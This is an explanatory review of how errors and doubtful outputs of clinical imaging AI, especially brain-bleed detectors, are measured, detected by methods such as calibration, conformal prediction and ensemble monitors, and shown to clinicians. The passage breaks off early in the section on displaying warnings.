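# Unexpected outputs of clinical AI: how they are detected, shown to clinicians and planned for

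## What clinical AI tells its users, and when an output counts as unexpected

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyses data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a recorded consultation, and returns a result for a clinician to use. Most of it works on medical images. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US regulator had authorised by December 2025. Commercial products are usually closed systems, so the clinician sees a result but not how the software produced it. Some results are wrong, some concern patients the tool was not validated for, and some never arrive, often with no sign to the clinician that there is a problem.

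### The kinds of output and when they arrive

The simplest output is a flag, which marks a scan that the software has classed as suspicious. The flag may reach staff as a phone notification, an email or a mark in the radiologist's list of unread scans, often before anyone has opened the images. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of software that detects bleeding inside the skull. It lists turnaround times from under two to about ten minutes after the scan, based partly on vendors' claims.

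Many flags also triage scans by moving them up the reading queue, so scans without a flag wait longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a triage device narrowly, as one that identifies or prioritises urgent images and gives no other information from its analysis. A radiologist who opens a prioritised scan knows that the software rated it suspicious but has to find the reason unaided.

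Other imaging tools are used while the radiologist reads the images. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth researchers weigh safety of using AI as breast imaging triage tool*, a trade-press report on mammography, distinguishes software that marks suspicious regions, software that scores or categorises them, and software that does both. It also lists triage tools and autonomous tools that interpret an image without a clinician. Some software takes measurements during the reading, such as the volume of a lung nodule. Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*, a copy of the US rule on image-processing software, treats these measurements as an aid to interpretation by a trained practitioner. They often go into the radiology report and help determine when the patient should return.

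A risk score, such as an estimate that a patient is developing sepsis, reaches the ward during care and may change as new data come in. The score needs to be linked to an action, and *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, calls a tool unready for practice if nobody can explain what staff should do differently when its output appears. Generated text, such as a draft reply to a patient or a consultation note, usually arrives after the clinical encounter, and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises it. According to AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, these tools change the clinician's role from making the diagnosis or writing the message to reviewing it, often with little insight into how the software produced it.

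### Counting right and wrong outputs

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 head scans, 100 show a bleed and 900 do not. A tool flags 90 of the 100 with a bleed and leaves 855 of the 900 without one unflagged.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of scans that show the condition, here 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of bleeds that the tool flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of clear scans that it leaves unflagged, 855 out of 900, or 95%. Sensitivity and specificity start from whether a bleed is present, which the clinician does not yet know. The clinician can see whether the tool flagged the scan, so the predictive values are more useful when reading its output. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are right, 90 out of 135, or 67%,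 so one flag in three is a false alarm. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged scans that are clear, 855 out of 865, or just under 99%, so about one unflagged scan in 87 has a bleed that the tool missed.

The example is close to what commercial products achieve on average. Alhasan and colleagues calculated a pooled sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 95.1% for these products. In a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity was 95.3% for commercial and research software together.

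Predictive values change with prevalence even when the software stays the same. If the same tool reads 1,000 scans from a department where only 20 patients have a bleed, it flags 18 of those patients along with 49 clear scans, and the positive predictive value falls from 67% to 27%. Alhasan and colleagues calculated positive predictive values from about 50% in emergency departments with few bleeds to 89% among high-risk trauma patients. A figure from one hospital's trauma unit is therefore a poor guide to how far a doctor in another hospital's walk-in clinic should trust a flag.

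Averages also hide how much products differ. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three authorised tools on the same 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, where 4.5% of patients had a bleed. Sensitivity was 61%, 64% and 90%, and positive predictive value was 51%, 54% and 80%. At that prevalence, the tool in the running example would have a positive predictive value of only about 46%. The best of the three products had almost the same sensitivity as that tool, but its specificity was four points higher, at 99%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in positive predictive value.

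Sensitivity also varies with the type of bleed. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, an analysis of 4,203 head scans, 9.2% of which showed a bleed, found that the product Viz.ai ICH had an overall sensitivity of 85%. In a subset of cases sorted by type, sensitivity was 94% for bleeds within the brain tissue and 44% for bleeds into the brain's fluid-filled chambers. US regulations, copied in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, require makers of triage tools to test diagnostic accuracy and break the results down by characteristics of the lesion, stage of disease and imaging equipment.

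Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is the least informative of the common measures. In the running example, a tool that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a study of chest X-rays in primary care, reported 95% accuracy for software with a sensitivity of only 48%. Accuracy was high because most of the images showed none of the conditions the software was looking for, and it rarely flagged those images.

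The software raises most flags when a continuous score exceeds a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds and produces more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold in the running example caught 95 bleeds and doubled the false alarms to 90. Five patients would benefit, but barely half the flags would be right. Developers have to choose a threshold, and for triage they tend to favour sensitivity, so some of a tool's false alarms result from a deliberate choice to miss fewer bleeds. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a bleed detector whose developers made this choice. They reached a negative predictive value of 99.2% and accepted lower specificity and accuracy than in the first version.

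### What the outputs are judged against

All of these figures depend on knowing which scans show a bleed. The best available answer is the *reference standard*, and an output that differs from it is a *misjudgment*. In its guidance for British National Health Service hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard, but accepts follow-up imaging or the radiologist's own report.

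The choice of reference standard can make a correct output count as an error. In Stockholm, two radiologists read every scan, the second a few days after the first, and both missed eight bleeds that at least one of the tools flagged. An audit that used the final report as its standard would have counted those eight correct flags as false alarms.

Järlevi and colleagues avoided this by sending every scan that either radiologist or any tool read as positive or inconclusive to another radiologist and, in doubtful cases, to a neuroradiologist. Of these 385 scans, 176 showed a bleed. The researchers accepted the other 3,517 as clear because all five readings were negative. If both radiologists and all three tools missed a bleed, the scan would count as a true negative, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make their specificity and negative predictive values slightly too high.

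This shortcut is common because expert time is scarce. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a prospective study of 9,954 head scans that assumed the software and the report were correct when they agreed, and had neuroradiologists review only the 447 disagreements. Expert review also has limits. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, notes that readers disagree substantially about small clots and that routine practice often overdiagnoses them. For such findings, a "wrong" output is one that differs from the best available answer, which may change.

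### Five senses of "unexpected"

An output can be unexpected because it is wrong, falls outside the tool's intended use, is statistically unusual, conflicts with the clinician's own finding, or is missing when it was due. These reasons sometimes overlap, but none implies another.

Most wrong outputs look ordinary. In the running example, the 10 scans with missed bleeds appear on the screen without a flag, exactly as the 855 clear scans do. A misjudgment without a warning is a *silent failure*, and missed findings are the clearest case because nothing prompts a second look. A false alarm at least brings someone to the image, where they may recognise the error. Of the 110 structures that one Stockholm tool wrongly marked, 85 were the membrane between the two halves of the brain or a neighbouring vein, which a radiologist recognises at once. But another tool's false marks included 17 that the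 reviewers could not attribute to any structure or artefact.

Unusual outputs can be correct. Only one of the 256 separate findings in the Stockholm patients was an epidural bleed, which collects between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, so a correct flag on it would be statistically rare. Fang and colleagues built a system that warns radiologists when a bleed detector's output looks uncertain, and they list warnings on correct outputs among its drawbacks.

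An output that conflicts with the clinician's judgment is less likely to be wrong than it seems at the time. The first reader in Stockholm, usually a trainee on call, missed 24 of the 176 bleeds, and the best of the three tools flagged 17 of them. The same tool raised 39 false alarms in the whole study. Even if all 39 were on scans that the first reader had called clear, the tool would have been right in 17 of the 56 cases where it flagged a scan the reader had cleared, or 30%. In that case, a doctor who dismissed every flag that contradicted a first impression would be right more often than not, but would miss 17 bleeds.

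*Intended use* means the patients, images and purposes for which the maker validated the tool and the regulator authorised it. One mammography product, whose US authorisation summary Innolitics reprints, is for radiologists who want to prioritise two-dimensional screening mammograms within their normal worklist. Its published accuracy figures don't apply to any other kind of image. Outputs on other images may well be correct, but nobody has measured how often. Intended use can also be unclear. The Royal College of Radiologists cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices, and tells hospitals to get the vendor's written confirmation of the target population.

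Clinical AI can also fail to produce a usable result. Alhasan and colleagues report technical failure rates between 1.9% and 5.2% for commercial bleed detectors, including processing errors and results too poor to use. Across 1,000 scans, that is 19 to 52 cases without a usable result, more than the 10 bleeds that the tool in the running example misses. Only a few of the patients in those cases will have a bleed, but if the reading list displays a failed analysis in the same way as a negative one, the radiologist cannot tell the two apart.

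### Three cases at the edge of the definition

Some software reports correct findings that nobody asked about. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* tested a detector for lung clots on the scans of cancer patients, whose clots radiologists had often left unreported. The software made three false-positive and seven false-negative calls. A correct flag of this kind is not an error, and it counts as unexpected only if it contradicts the radiologist's report or if the scan lies outside the tool's intended use. It can still cause problems, and the study mentions unnecessary further tests to confirm small clots. A better detector would not solve these problems, because they depend on how the hospital responds to correct findings.

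A plausible measurement from a poor image is harder to classify. Software may return a believable nodule volume from a scan blurred by the patient's movement. If the maker's instructions exclude blurred scans, the output is outside intended use. If a better scan later gives a different volume, the first was wrong. Until then, the output may meet none of the five conditions and still deserve suspicion, because the evidence for the tool often comes from clearer images. For example, *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), an emergency-department study, excluded scans because of motion. A sharp image does not guarantee a correct measurement either. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit in which two versions of a nodule-measuring tool processed the same chest scans. The versions gave different nodule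 counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up. At least one version must have been wrong for each of those patients, but only the comparison revealed the error.

The third case is a scan that receives no flag because the tool does not cover the patient, such as a child's head scan in a hospital whose triage software is for adults. On the maker's terms, nothing has gone wrong because no output was due. Staff may disagree if they rely on the software to sort every head scan. Whether an output is due therefore has to depend on how the hospital works as well as on the product's label. By that standard, the missing flag is an unexpected output caused by how the hospital set up the queue.

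### Doubtful outputs, worsening tools and misuse

These cases call for different remedies. A doubtful output concerns one patient, and a warning is useful only if it reaches the clinician before they act. A decline in the tool's performance over time, known as drift, concerns many patients over weeks or months and cannot be detected from a single case. In the running example, chance alone moves the number of missed bleeds by about three either way (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3). Thirteen misses in the next thousand scans would therefore not prove that the tool was getting worse, though each of those thirteen patients would have needed a warning.

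Measuring the software alone cannot show whether people are using it as intended. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to check this separately from the algorithm's accuracy and from whether it processes all the relevant images on time. Staff can gradually develop automation bias, the habit of following an automated suggestion against the evidence or overlooking what it leaves unmarked, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity do not change. An emergency doctor who discharges a patient because no flag has appeared is using a triage tool to rule out a bleed. In the running example, that doctor would be right 855 times out of 865.

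## Detecting a doubtful output before the clinician acts on it

A hospital needs a further signal for each scan to tell a missed bleed from a clear scan before a doctor acts. The signal must be available within minutes and without knowing the right answer. It may come from the scan file, the tool's own score or other software that reads the same images. All these signals are indirect, so they can show that errors are more likely on a scan but not that the output is wrong.

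### Checks on the patient, the file and the image

The simplest checks run before the tool does. Software can compare the patient's age, the body part and the type of scan with the maker's intended use and hold back any scan outside it. This requires a statement of intended use precise enough for software to apply. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), PACS-AI, a platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, keeps a model off clinical displays until it has a label stating its intended use, eligible patients and failure modes. With an age rule, a hospital could tell the radiologist that a child's head scan has no flag because the tool doesn't cover children.

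Scans are sent as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, with a header that describes the patient and the scan. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) sets out tests for research datasets that a hospital could also run on live scans. The tests cover whether the pixel data are readable, how thick and far apart the slices are, and whether dates and patient details are consistent. *Multimodal Human-AI Synergy for Medical Imaging Quality Control* (2025) adds checks on left-right markers and on scans labelled "contrast-enhanced" that were taken without contrast agent. The contrast check matters for bleed detection because contrast agent and fresh blood both look bright on CT. The same project used trained models to judge chest X-rays, for example by counting ribs. Fewer than ten visible at the back suggests that the patient had not breathed in fully.

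Headers can be wrong, and a checker that reads both header and image may rely on the wrong one. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images and text together, as quality checkers for CT. Some models correctly identified a defect in the images but withdrew the finding when they were given contradicting header data after answering. When they received the same data together with the image, they were mostly cautious. The experiment used one image plane per series and a synthetic one-line header, so it identifies a weakness to test for but does not establish how often to expect it. The paper recommends validating inputs outside the model where possible.

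These checks work without access to the diagnostic tool, but they cannot detect when the tool has missed a bleed on a sharp, correctly labelled scan of an eligible patient.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A scan can pass every rule and still differ from the images on which the tool was trained, for instance because a new scanner reconstructs images differently. Out-of-distribution detection turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far that list lies from those of a reference collection. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

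d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x stands for the features of the new scan, μ for their averages in the reference collection, and Σ for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a deviation count more when the feature is normally steady. With a single feature, a scan 20 units from the average has a distance of 2 if the standard deviation is 10, and a distance of 10 if the standard deviation is 2. The hospital then picks a cut-off, such as the distance that 99% of reference scans stay below.

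The maker can compare a new scan with the training images, using features taken from inside the tool. A hospital usually has access to neither the images nor the features, but it can extract features with a separate model and compare new scans with its own past scans. This comparison can miss scans that are common at the hospital but unlike the training images. If the training data included nobody like the hospital's patients, few scans would trigger a warning, even though all of them would differ from the training images.

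*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) applies a distance score to software that outlines organs on MRI scans. The score compares each outlined image with labelled cases from a reference site and needs no access to the software's internals. The paper also points out that when researchers test such a score on scans pooled from several hospitals, it can do well by ranking hospitals with easy scans above those with hard ones, while giving little information about which outlines within a hospital are wrong. A hospital that relies on a pooled result may therefore overestimate how well the score will detect errors in its own scans.

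Distance-based methods measure how unfamiliar an image is, but many errors occur on familiar images. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, note that these methods cope with large shifts but struggle with subtle errors inside the training distribution. The methods can also warn about correct outputs, such as a model's flag on a rare epidural bleed.

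### The tool's own confidence

The score behind a flag is often a probability, so an output close to the threshold is an obvious one to doubt. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how well this idea holds when a classifier is used at a new hospital. They trained two chest X-ray classifiers on images from one US hospital and ran them on images from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the classifier and site, between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong.

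The researchers measured confidence as the distance between the score and the threshold. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong flag, the correct flag had the higher confidence 61% to 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A clinician who trusted only the more confident half of the flags from one classifier in Hanoi would have been wrong about 42% of them, compared with 57% if they had trusted every flag. Confidence was better at separating missed findings from correct negatives, doing so in 70% to 84% of pairs, because many of the misses scored just below the threshold.

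The threshold may be wrong for a new hospital. At Stanford, one classifier flagged only one of the 121 X-rays that showed fluid in the lungs (oedema), although its sensitivity for oedema had been 42% at the original hospital. It still usually gave X-rays with oedema higher scores than X-rays without it, but the scores had shifted below the old threshold. Chapagai and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to reset thresholds on a local sample before use.

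They also tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Wrong flags, like correct ones, usually drew on evidence inside the chest rather than on something outside it, such as a marker at the edge of the film. Adding the heatmap's location to an error detector based on confidence raised its area under the curve by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one classifier, the link between a plausible heatmap and a correct output reversed between hospitals.

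A probability is also useful only if it means what it appears to mean. Suppose a tool gives 200 scans a bleed probability of 90%, and 150 of them show a bleed. The observed share is 75%, so the tool was overconfident by 15 points. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups outputs by stated probability, takes the gap in each group regardless of sign, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

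ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |observed share in group b − mean stated probability in group b|

An ECE of zero means that stated and observed frequencies match in every group. The simplest correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the tool's raw score by a single number chosen on labelled cases. A raw score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%; divided by 2, it corresponds to 82%. The corrected probabilities match observed frequencies more closely, but they separate right from wrong outputs no better than before, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the scans in the same order of confidence.

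Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model many times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) tried both this method and temperature scaling on a brain-bleed detector and a lung-clot detector. Temperature scaling cut the bleed detector's ECE from 0.051 to 0.032 but left the clot detector's at 0.24. Monte Carlo dropout made almost no difference to either.

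A well-calibrated model still makes confident errors. Among outputs with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%, one in 20 is wrong, and the clinician sees the same score for all 20. Medical imaging models are also often overconfident, as *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, trace part of the problem to the use of a single score, which leaves out much of what the network has computed about an image. Their method checks whether the network's internal features are typical of the predicted class. It improved error detection for general image classifiers, but it needs access to internal features that commercial products do not expose.

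### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and limits how often the set leaves out the right one. The hospital starts with labelled scans that the tool has not been trained on, say 999. It gives each scan a score, which is one minus the probability that the tool gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad prediction. To leave out the right answer at most 5% of the time, the hospital sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as its cutoff, because 950 is 95% of 1,000, the number of scans plus one.

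Suppose that limit is 0.70. The set for a new scan then contains every answer that the tool gives a probability of at least 0.30. If the probability of a bleed is 0.10, the set contains only "no bleed". If it is 0.45, the set contains both answers, and the tool has in effect abstained and passed the scan to a person.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore falls within the first 950 places at least 95% of the time, however poor the tool is. A poor tool produces more sets containing both answers, which take up radiologists' time.

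The 95% guarantee is an average over all scans, so the errors can be concentrated in one group. In the running example, it allows errors on 50 of 1,000 scans, and all 50 could be bleeds. The sets could then contain only "no bleed" for half of the 100 patients who have one. A hospital can calculate separate limits for scans with and without a bleed, which gives each group its own guarantee, but this requires enough labelled bleeds. Either version loses its guarantee when a new scanner or a different mix of patients makes new scans unlike the labelled ones.

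Conformal prediction is also little help with a tool that gives only a yes or a no. Every right answer scores 0 and every wrong answer scores 1. Depending on the tool's overall error rate, the prediction set contains either just the tool's answer for every scan or both answers for every scan, so it can't show which scans are doubtful.

### Agreement among several models

If several models read the same scan and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, recommend training several versions of a model and treating the spread of their predictions as a measure of doubt, a method called *deep ensembles*. Only someone who can retrain the product can build such an ensemble, but a hospital can run separate models for the same task alongside the product.

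Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), the source of the uncertainty warnings mentioned earlier, works this way. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 public head CT studies. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a bleed or not, and EMM counts how many agree with the detection tool being monitored. EMM needs only the scan and the tool's yes-or-no output.

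The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 head CT studies from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. They used it with an FDA-cleared commercial tool and with an open-source model that had come second in a 2019 competition. With advice from radiologists, they defined three levels of confidence based on how accurate the commercial tool was at each level of agreement.

| Tool's output | Raised confidence | Similar confidence | Lowered confidence |
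|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 of 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | none agrees |

The rule for lowered confidence is much stricter when the tool reports no bleed. In most departments the great majority of scans have no bleed, so a looser rule would produce many warnings on correct outputs.

The published counts for the commercial tool show what agreement can and cannot reveal. The preprint labels the counts "ICH positive" and "ICH negative" (ICH is intracranial haemorrhage). They add up to the known numbers of scans with and without a bleed only if the labels refer to the tool's output, so the labels have that meaning in the table.

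| Commercial tool's output | All five agree | At least one disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, correct | 632 | 151 | 783 |
| No bleed, correct | 847 | 697 | 1,544 |
| False alarm | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Missed bleed | 117 | 415 | 532 |
| Total | 1,617 | 1,302 | 2,919 |

The tool made 592 errors. At least one of the five networks disagreed with the wrong output in 454 of them, but all five agreed with it in the other 138 (23%). These were silent failures, made worse by a label of increased confidence. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports such failures as 4% of all scans, most of which the tool had read correctly, rather than as a share of errors.

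The tool's output was wrong on 35% of the 1,302 scans with some disagreement, compared with 8.5% of the scans with full agreement. Still, about two-thirds of the disagreements concerned a correct output. Full agreement was also less reassuring when the output was negative. Of the 964 scans on which the tool and all five networks reported no bleed, 117 (12%) had one. However, 45% of the scans in the test set had a bleed. At a prevalence of 5%, the same error rates would leave a bleed in slightly under 1% of the scans unanimously reported as negative.

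The 138 shared errors also show that the networks are far from independent. If each network had guessed by coin toss, all five would have made the same error as the tool in only about 18 of its 592 errors. Most of the shared errors involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resemble blood. In a smaller set of 281 scans, when a bleed was present, its volume influenced agreement most, so the monitor's confidence tended to be lowest for small bleeds, which are also hard for the tool. Shared training data could add to the problem, and Fang and colleagues don't know whether the commercial tool's maker used the same public scans.

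Larger general-purpose systems also share errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave 32 difficult cases from real patients to seven AI systems that read both images and text. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and six recommended the same operation for a patient who needed no surgery. None of the systems expressed doubt on any case it failed. A hospital that compared their answers on the surgical case would have found the same wrong treatment in six of the seven.

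### Accuracy gained and reviews wasted

To estimate the monitor's practical value, Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist would review every output whose confidence had been lowered and correct every one that was wrong. They compared the resulting gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, meaning correct outputs that the monitor sent for review. They resampled the scans to represent departments where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed.

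| Prevalence | Bleed reported: relative accuracy gain | Bleed reported: false alarms | No bleed reported: relative accuracy gain | No bleed reported: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

These figures come from the preprint, which states that false alarms on negative outputs "did not exceed" the gains at 15% and 5% prevalence. That is plainly untrue at 5%. Stanford Medicine's summary of the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025 reports the opposite, that unnecessary reviews outweighed the gains at lower prevalence. Fang and colleagues agree in their policy brief that this is often so. For positive outputs, Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports a gain of up to 38.57% and false alarms under 1% in the published version,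 which is consistent with the preprint.

Comparing the gains directly with the false-alarm rates is misleading because they have different denominators. Each gain is relative to the tool's accuracy on one kind of output, positive or negative. For positive outputs, the false-alarm rate falls almost exactly in proportion to prevalence, which makes sense only if it is a share of all scans. The counts above give the tool a sensitivity of 59.5% and a specificity of 96.3%, so both columns can be converted into numbers of scans. At 5% prevalence, for example, the tool correctly reports no bleed on 914 of 1,000 scans, so a gain of 0.41% adds just under four correct results.

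| Prevalence, per 1,000 scans | Tool's false alarms corrected | Unneeded reviews | Missed bleeds corrected | Unneeded reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The case against warnings on negative outputs looks weaker in counts than in percentages. At 15% prevalence, 24 extra reviews would correct 11 missed bleeds. A department might well accept that, since a missed bleed is usually worse than a wasted review. Even at 5%, 18 reviews would correct four. The actual benefit to patients would be smaller, because a radiologist reads the scans anyway and would find some of the bleeds without a warning.

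The monitor also detects disagreement on many more missed bleeds than it warns about. At least one network disagreed on 78% of the missed bleeds, but at 30% prevalence only 23 of the 121 bleeds that the tool would miss are corrected. That is about a fifth, and the share is the same at the other two prevalence levels. Most of the remaining disagreements are classed as "similar confidence", which gives the radiologist no particular reason to look again. The lowered-confidence rule catches about a third of the tool's false alarms.

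A hospital has to know its own prevalence to use any of this. In the preprint's survey of 8,935 studies at Stanford, 35% of in-patient scans showed a bleed, compared with 9% of out-patient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. Those figures would put the emergency department near the bottom row of the table. Stanford Medicine and Carey, however, both associate emergency departments with the highest prevalence, which would make warnings on negative outputs most worthwhile there.

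Building such a monitor takes labelled scans for every task it covers. Performance improved as the number of training studies rose to about 10,000 and the number of networks to four or five, then levelled off. The policy brief also reports differences in performance between genders, age groups and racial groups. The assumption of perfect correction leaves open how radiologists respond to a displayed warning.

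### Stability under small changes to the image

A small rotation or a little extra noise shouldn't change a diagnosis. If it changes a model's response, the original output may have been unreliable. Shu and colleagues measured sensitivity to rotation using a separate image model instead of the diagnostic tool. They rotated each chest X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions, passed all the versions through the separate model, and added up how far each rotated version's features were from the original's.

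They then sorted 42,918 test images by stability and ran three classifiers on them. Sensitivity was 25 to 30 percentage points lower in the least stable quarter than in the more stable groups, and the gap remained after they matched the groups for prevalence. Yet average confidence was highest in the least stable quarter. For fluid around the lungs, one classifier's average confidence rose from 77% in the most stable quarter to 91% in the least stable. Part of this rise was justified, because it came from images without the condition, where a confident "no" is correct. But a radiologist who checked only low-confidence outputs would still overlook many of the misses.

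Instability has causes other than error. Patients in the least stable quarter were on average 11 years younger than those in the most stable quarter and more likely to be Black or Hispanic, so a review rule based on stability would affect some groups more than others. Stable outputs can also be wrong. Even in the second most stable quarter, the three classifiers missed 22% to 33% of collapsed lungs.

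Le and colleagues, in work from September 2026, applied changes to the scan and sent every version through the diagnostic model itself, a method called *test-time augmentation*. They altered each CT scan in six ways, including rotation, motion blur and added noise, at three strengths each. Their best method, DualTTA, learns from labelled cases how much weight each of the 18 altered versions deserves, and blends their weighted average with the original probability:

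new probability = (1 − ω) × original + ω × weighted average

If the original probability is 95%, the weighted average is 75% and ω is 0.5, the new probability is 85%. The method normally reduces ω where needed to keep the tool's yes-or-no answer unchanged. The answer can change only when the weighted average is clearly more confident than the original probability.

DualTTA reduced the ECE from 0.239 to 0.109 for lung clots and from 0.051 to 0.029 for brain bleeds. It achieved a lower ECE than temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, although for bleeds the ensembles had a better Brier score, another measure of how accurate probabilities are. Combining the versions by taking the highest probability for each answer instead raised the ECE for bleeds to 0.229, more than four times the original value.

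The method brought the clot detector's predicted probabilities closer to the actual frequency of clots, but it did not make the models better at telling patients with a clot or bleed from those without. The clot detector was weak at this from the start, with an area under the curve of 0.65, and remained so.

The researchers simulated a commercial product whose internal workings a hospital can't access, rather than testing a real one. They adapted an open CT model to each task, froze it and used only its probabilities. The test scans came from the same datasets as the training scans. The results therefore don't show how the method would work on a commercial tool in a new hospital, where calibration is more likely to be poor. A hospital would also need to run the tool 19 times per scan, and the researchers used about 2,000 labelled scans for each task to set the weights.

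### What remains possible with a black-box tool

The FDA-cleared tool in the Stanford study gives a yes or no answer and marks suspicious slices. Its maker does not disclose the tool's design or training data, and Fang and colleagues describe all FDA-cleared radiology models in clinical use as black boxes. The methods a hospital can use depend on what the maker supplies, and each row of the table adds to the one above.

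| What the hospital receives | Methods it can use |
|---|---|
| A yes or no | Input checks, distance from its own past scans, image stability in a separate model, agreement with independent models |
| A probability for every scan | With labelled local scans: confidence ranking, calibration, conformal prediction, DualTTA |
| Internal features, or the means to alter or retrain the model | Distance from the training data in the tool's own features, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles |

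The boundaries aren't perfectly sharp. Le and colleagues class temperature scaling among the methods that need internal access, but for a yes-or-no question a hospital can recover the raw score from an unrounded probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). A hospital could also send altered scans to a tool that gives only a yes or no and count how often the answer changes, although the study didn't test this.

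Most of the methods in the first row assess only the scan, so an input check, a distance score or a separate stability test gives the same result whether or not the tool has reported a bleed. Only agreement with independent models takes the tool's answer into account, which makes it the most informative option for a closed product but also the most expensive to build. Few hospitals have a check like this. *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* (Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues, 2025) reports that most customers of commercial AI cannot measure its performance independently and rely on the vendor. The Stanford laboratory has since tried to lower the cost. *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* (Carey) describes a monitor that looks for missed findings and is trained on the hospital's own CT scans and written reports, without a structured label for each scan.

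## Showing the warning to the clinician

Once a check marks an output as doubtful, the hospital has to decide what to show the clinician. The options differ in what the clinician has to do and in the problems they cause when the warning is wrong.

| What the hospital does | What the clinician does next | Cost if the output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the output | Reads the case unaided | Loses correct help, perhaps a correct flag |
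| Shows it with a warning | Looks again before relying on it | Time, and some trust in later warnings |
| Shows a confidence level | Decides how much weight to give the output | May dismiss a correct output because of a low score |
| Interrupts the clinician | Stops and responds before continuing | Lost concentration, and a habit of clicking alerts away |
| Sends the case to a second reader | Waits for another opinion | An expert's time, and delay for this patient and others |

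Withholding an output makes sense when no evidence supports relying on it, such as when a tool validated only in adults flags a child's scan. It is harder to justify when the warnings are often wrong. In the Stanford test, at least one of the five monitoring networks disagreed with the bleed detector on 1,302 scans. Withholding those outputs would have kept 454 errors from the radiologist, but also 848 correct results, including 151 correctly flagged bleeds.

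A confidence level leaves the decision to the clinician, who may not know how to act on it. Fang and colleagues therefore link each level to a next step: proceed, look closer or seek a second opinion. They also cite evidence that doctors are more likely to use an output that comes with clear confidence information. This does harm when the confidence is misplaced, as it was for the 138 errors on which all five networks agreed with the tool.

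### Missing results must look missing

A withheld output leaves a gap on the screen, and so does an analysis that failed or never ran. A clinician can easily mistake that gap for a negative result.

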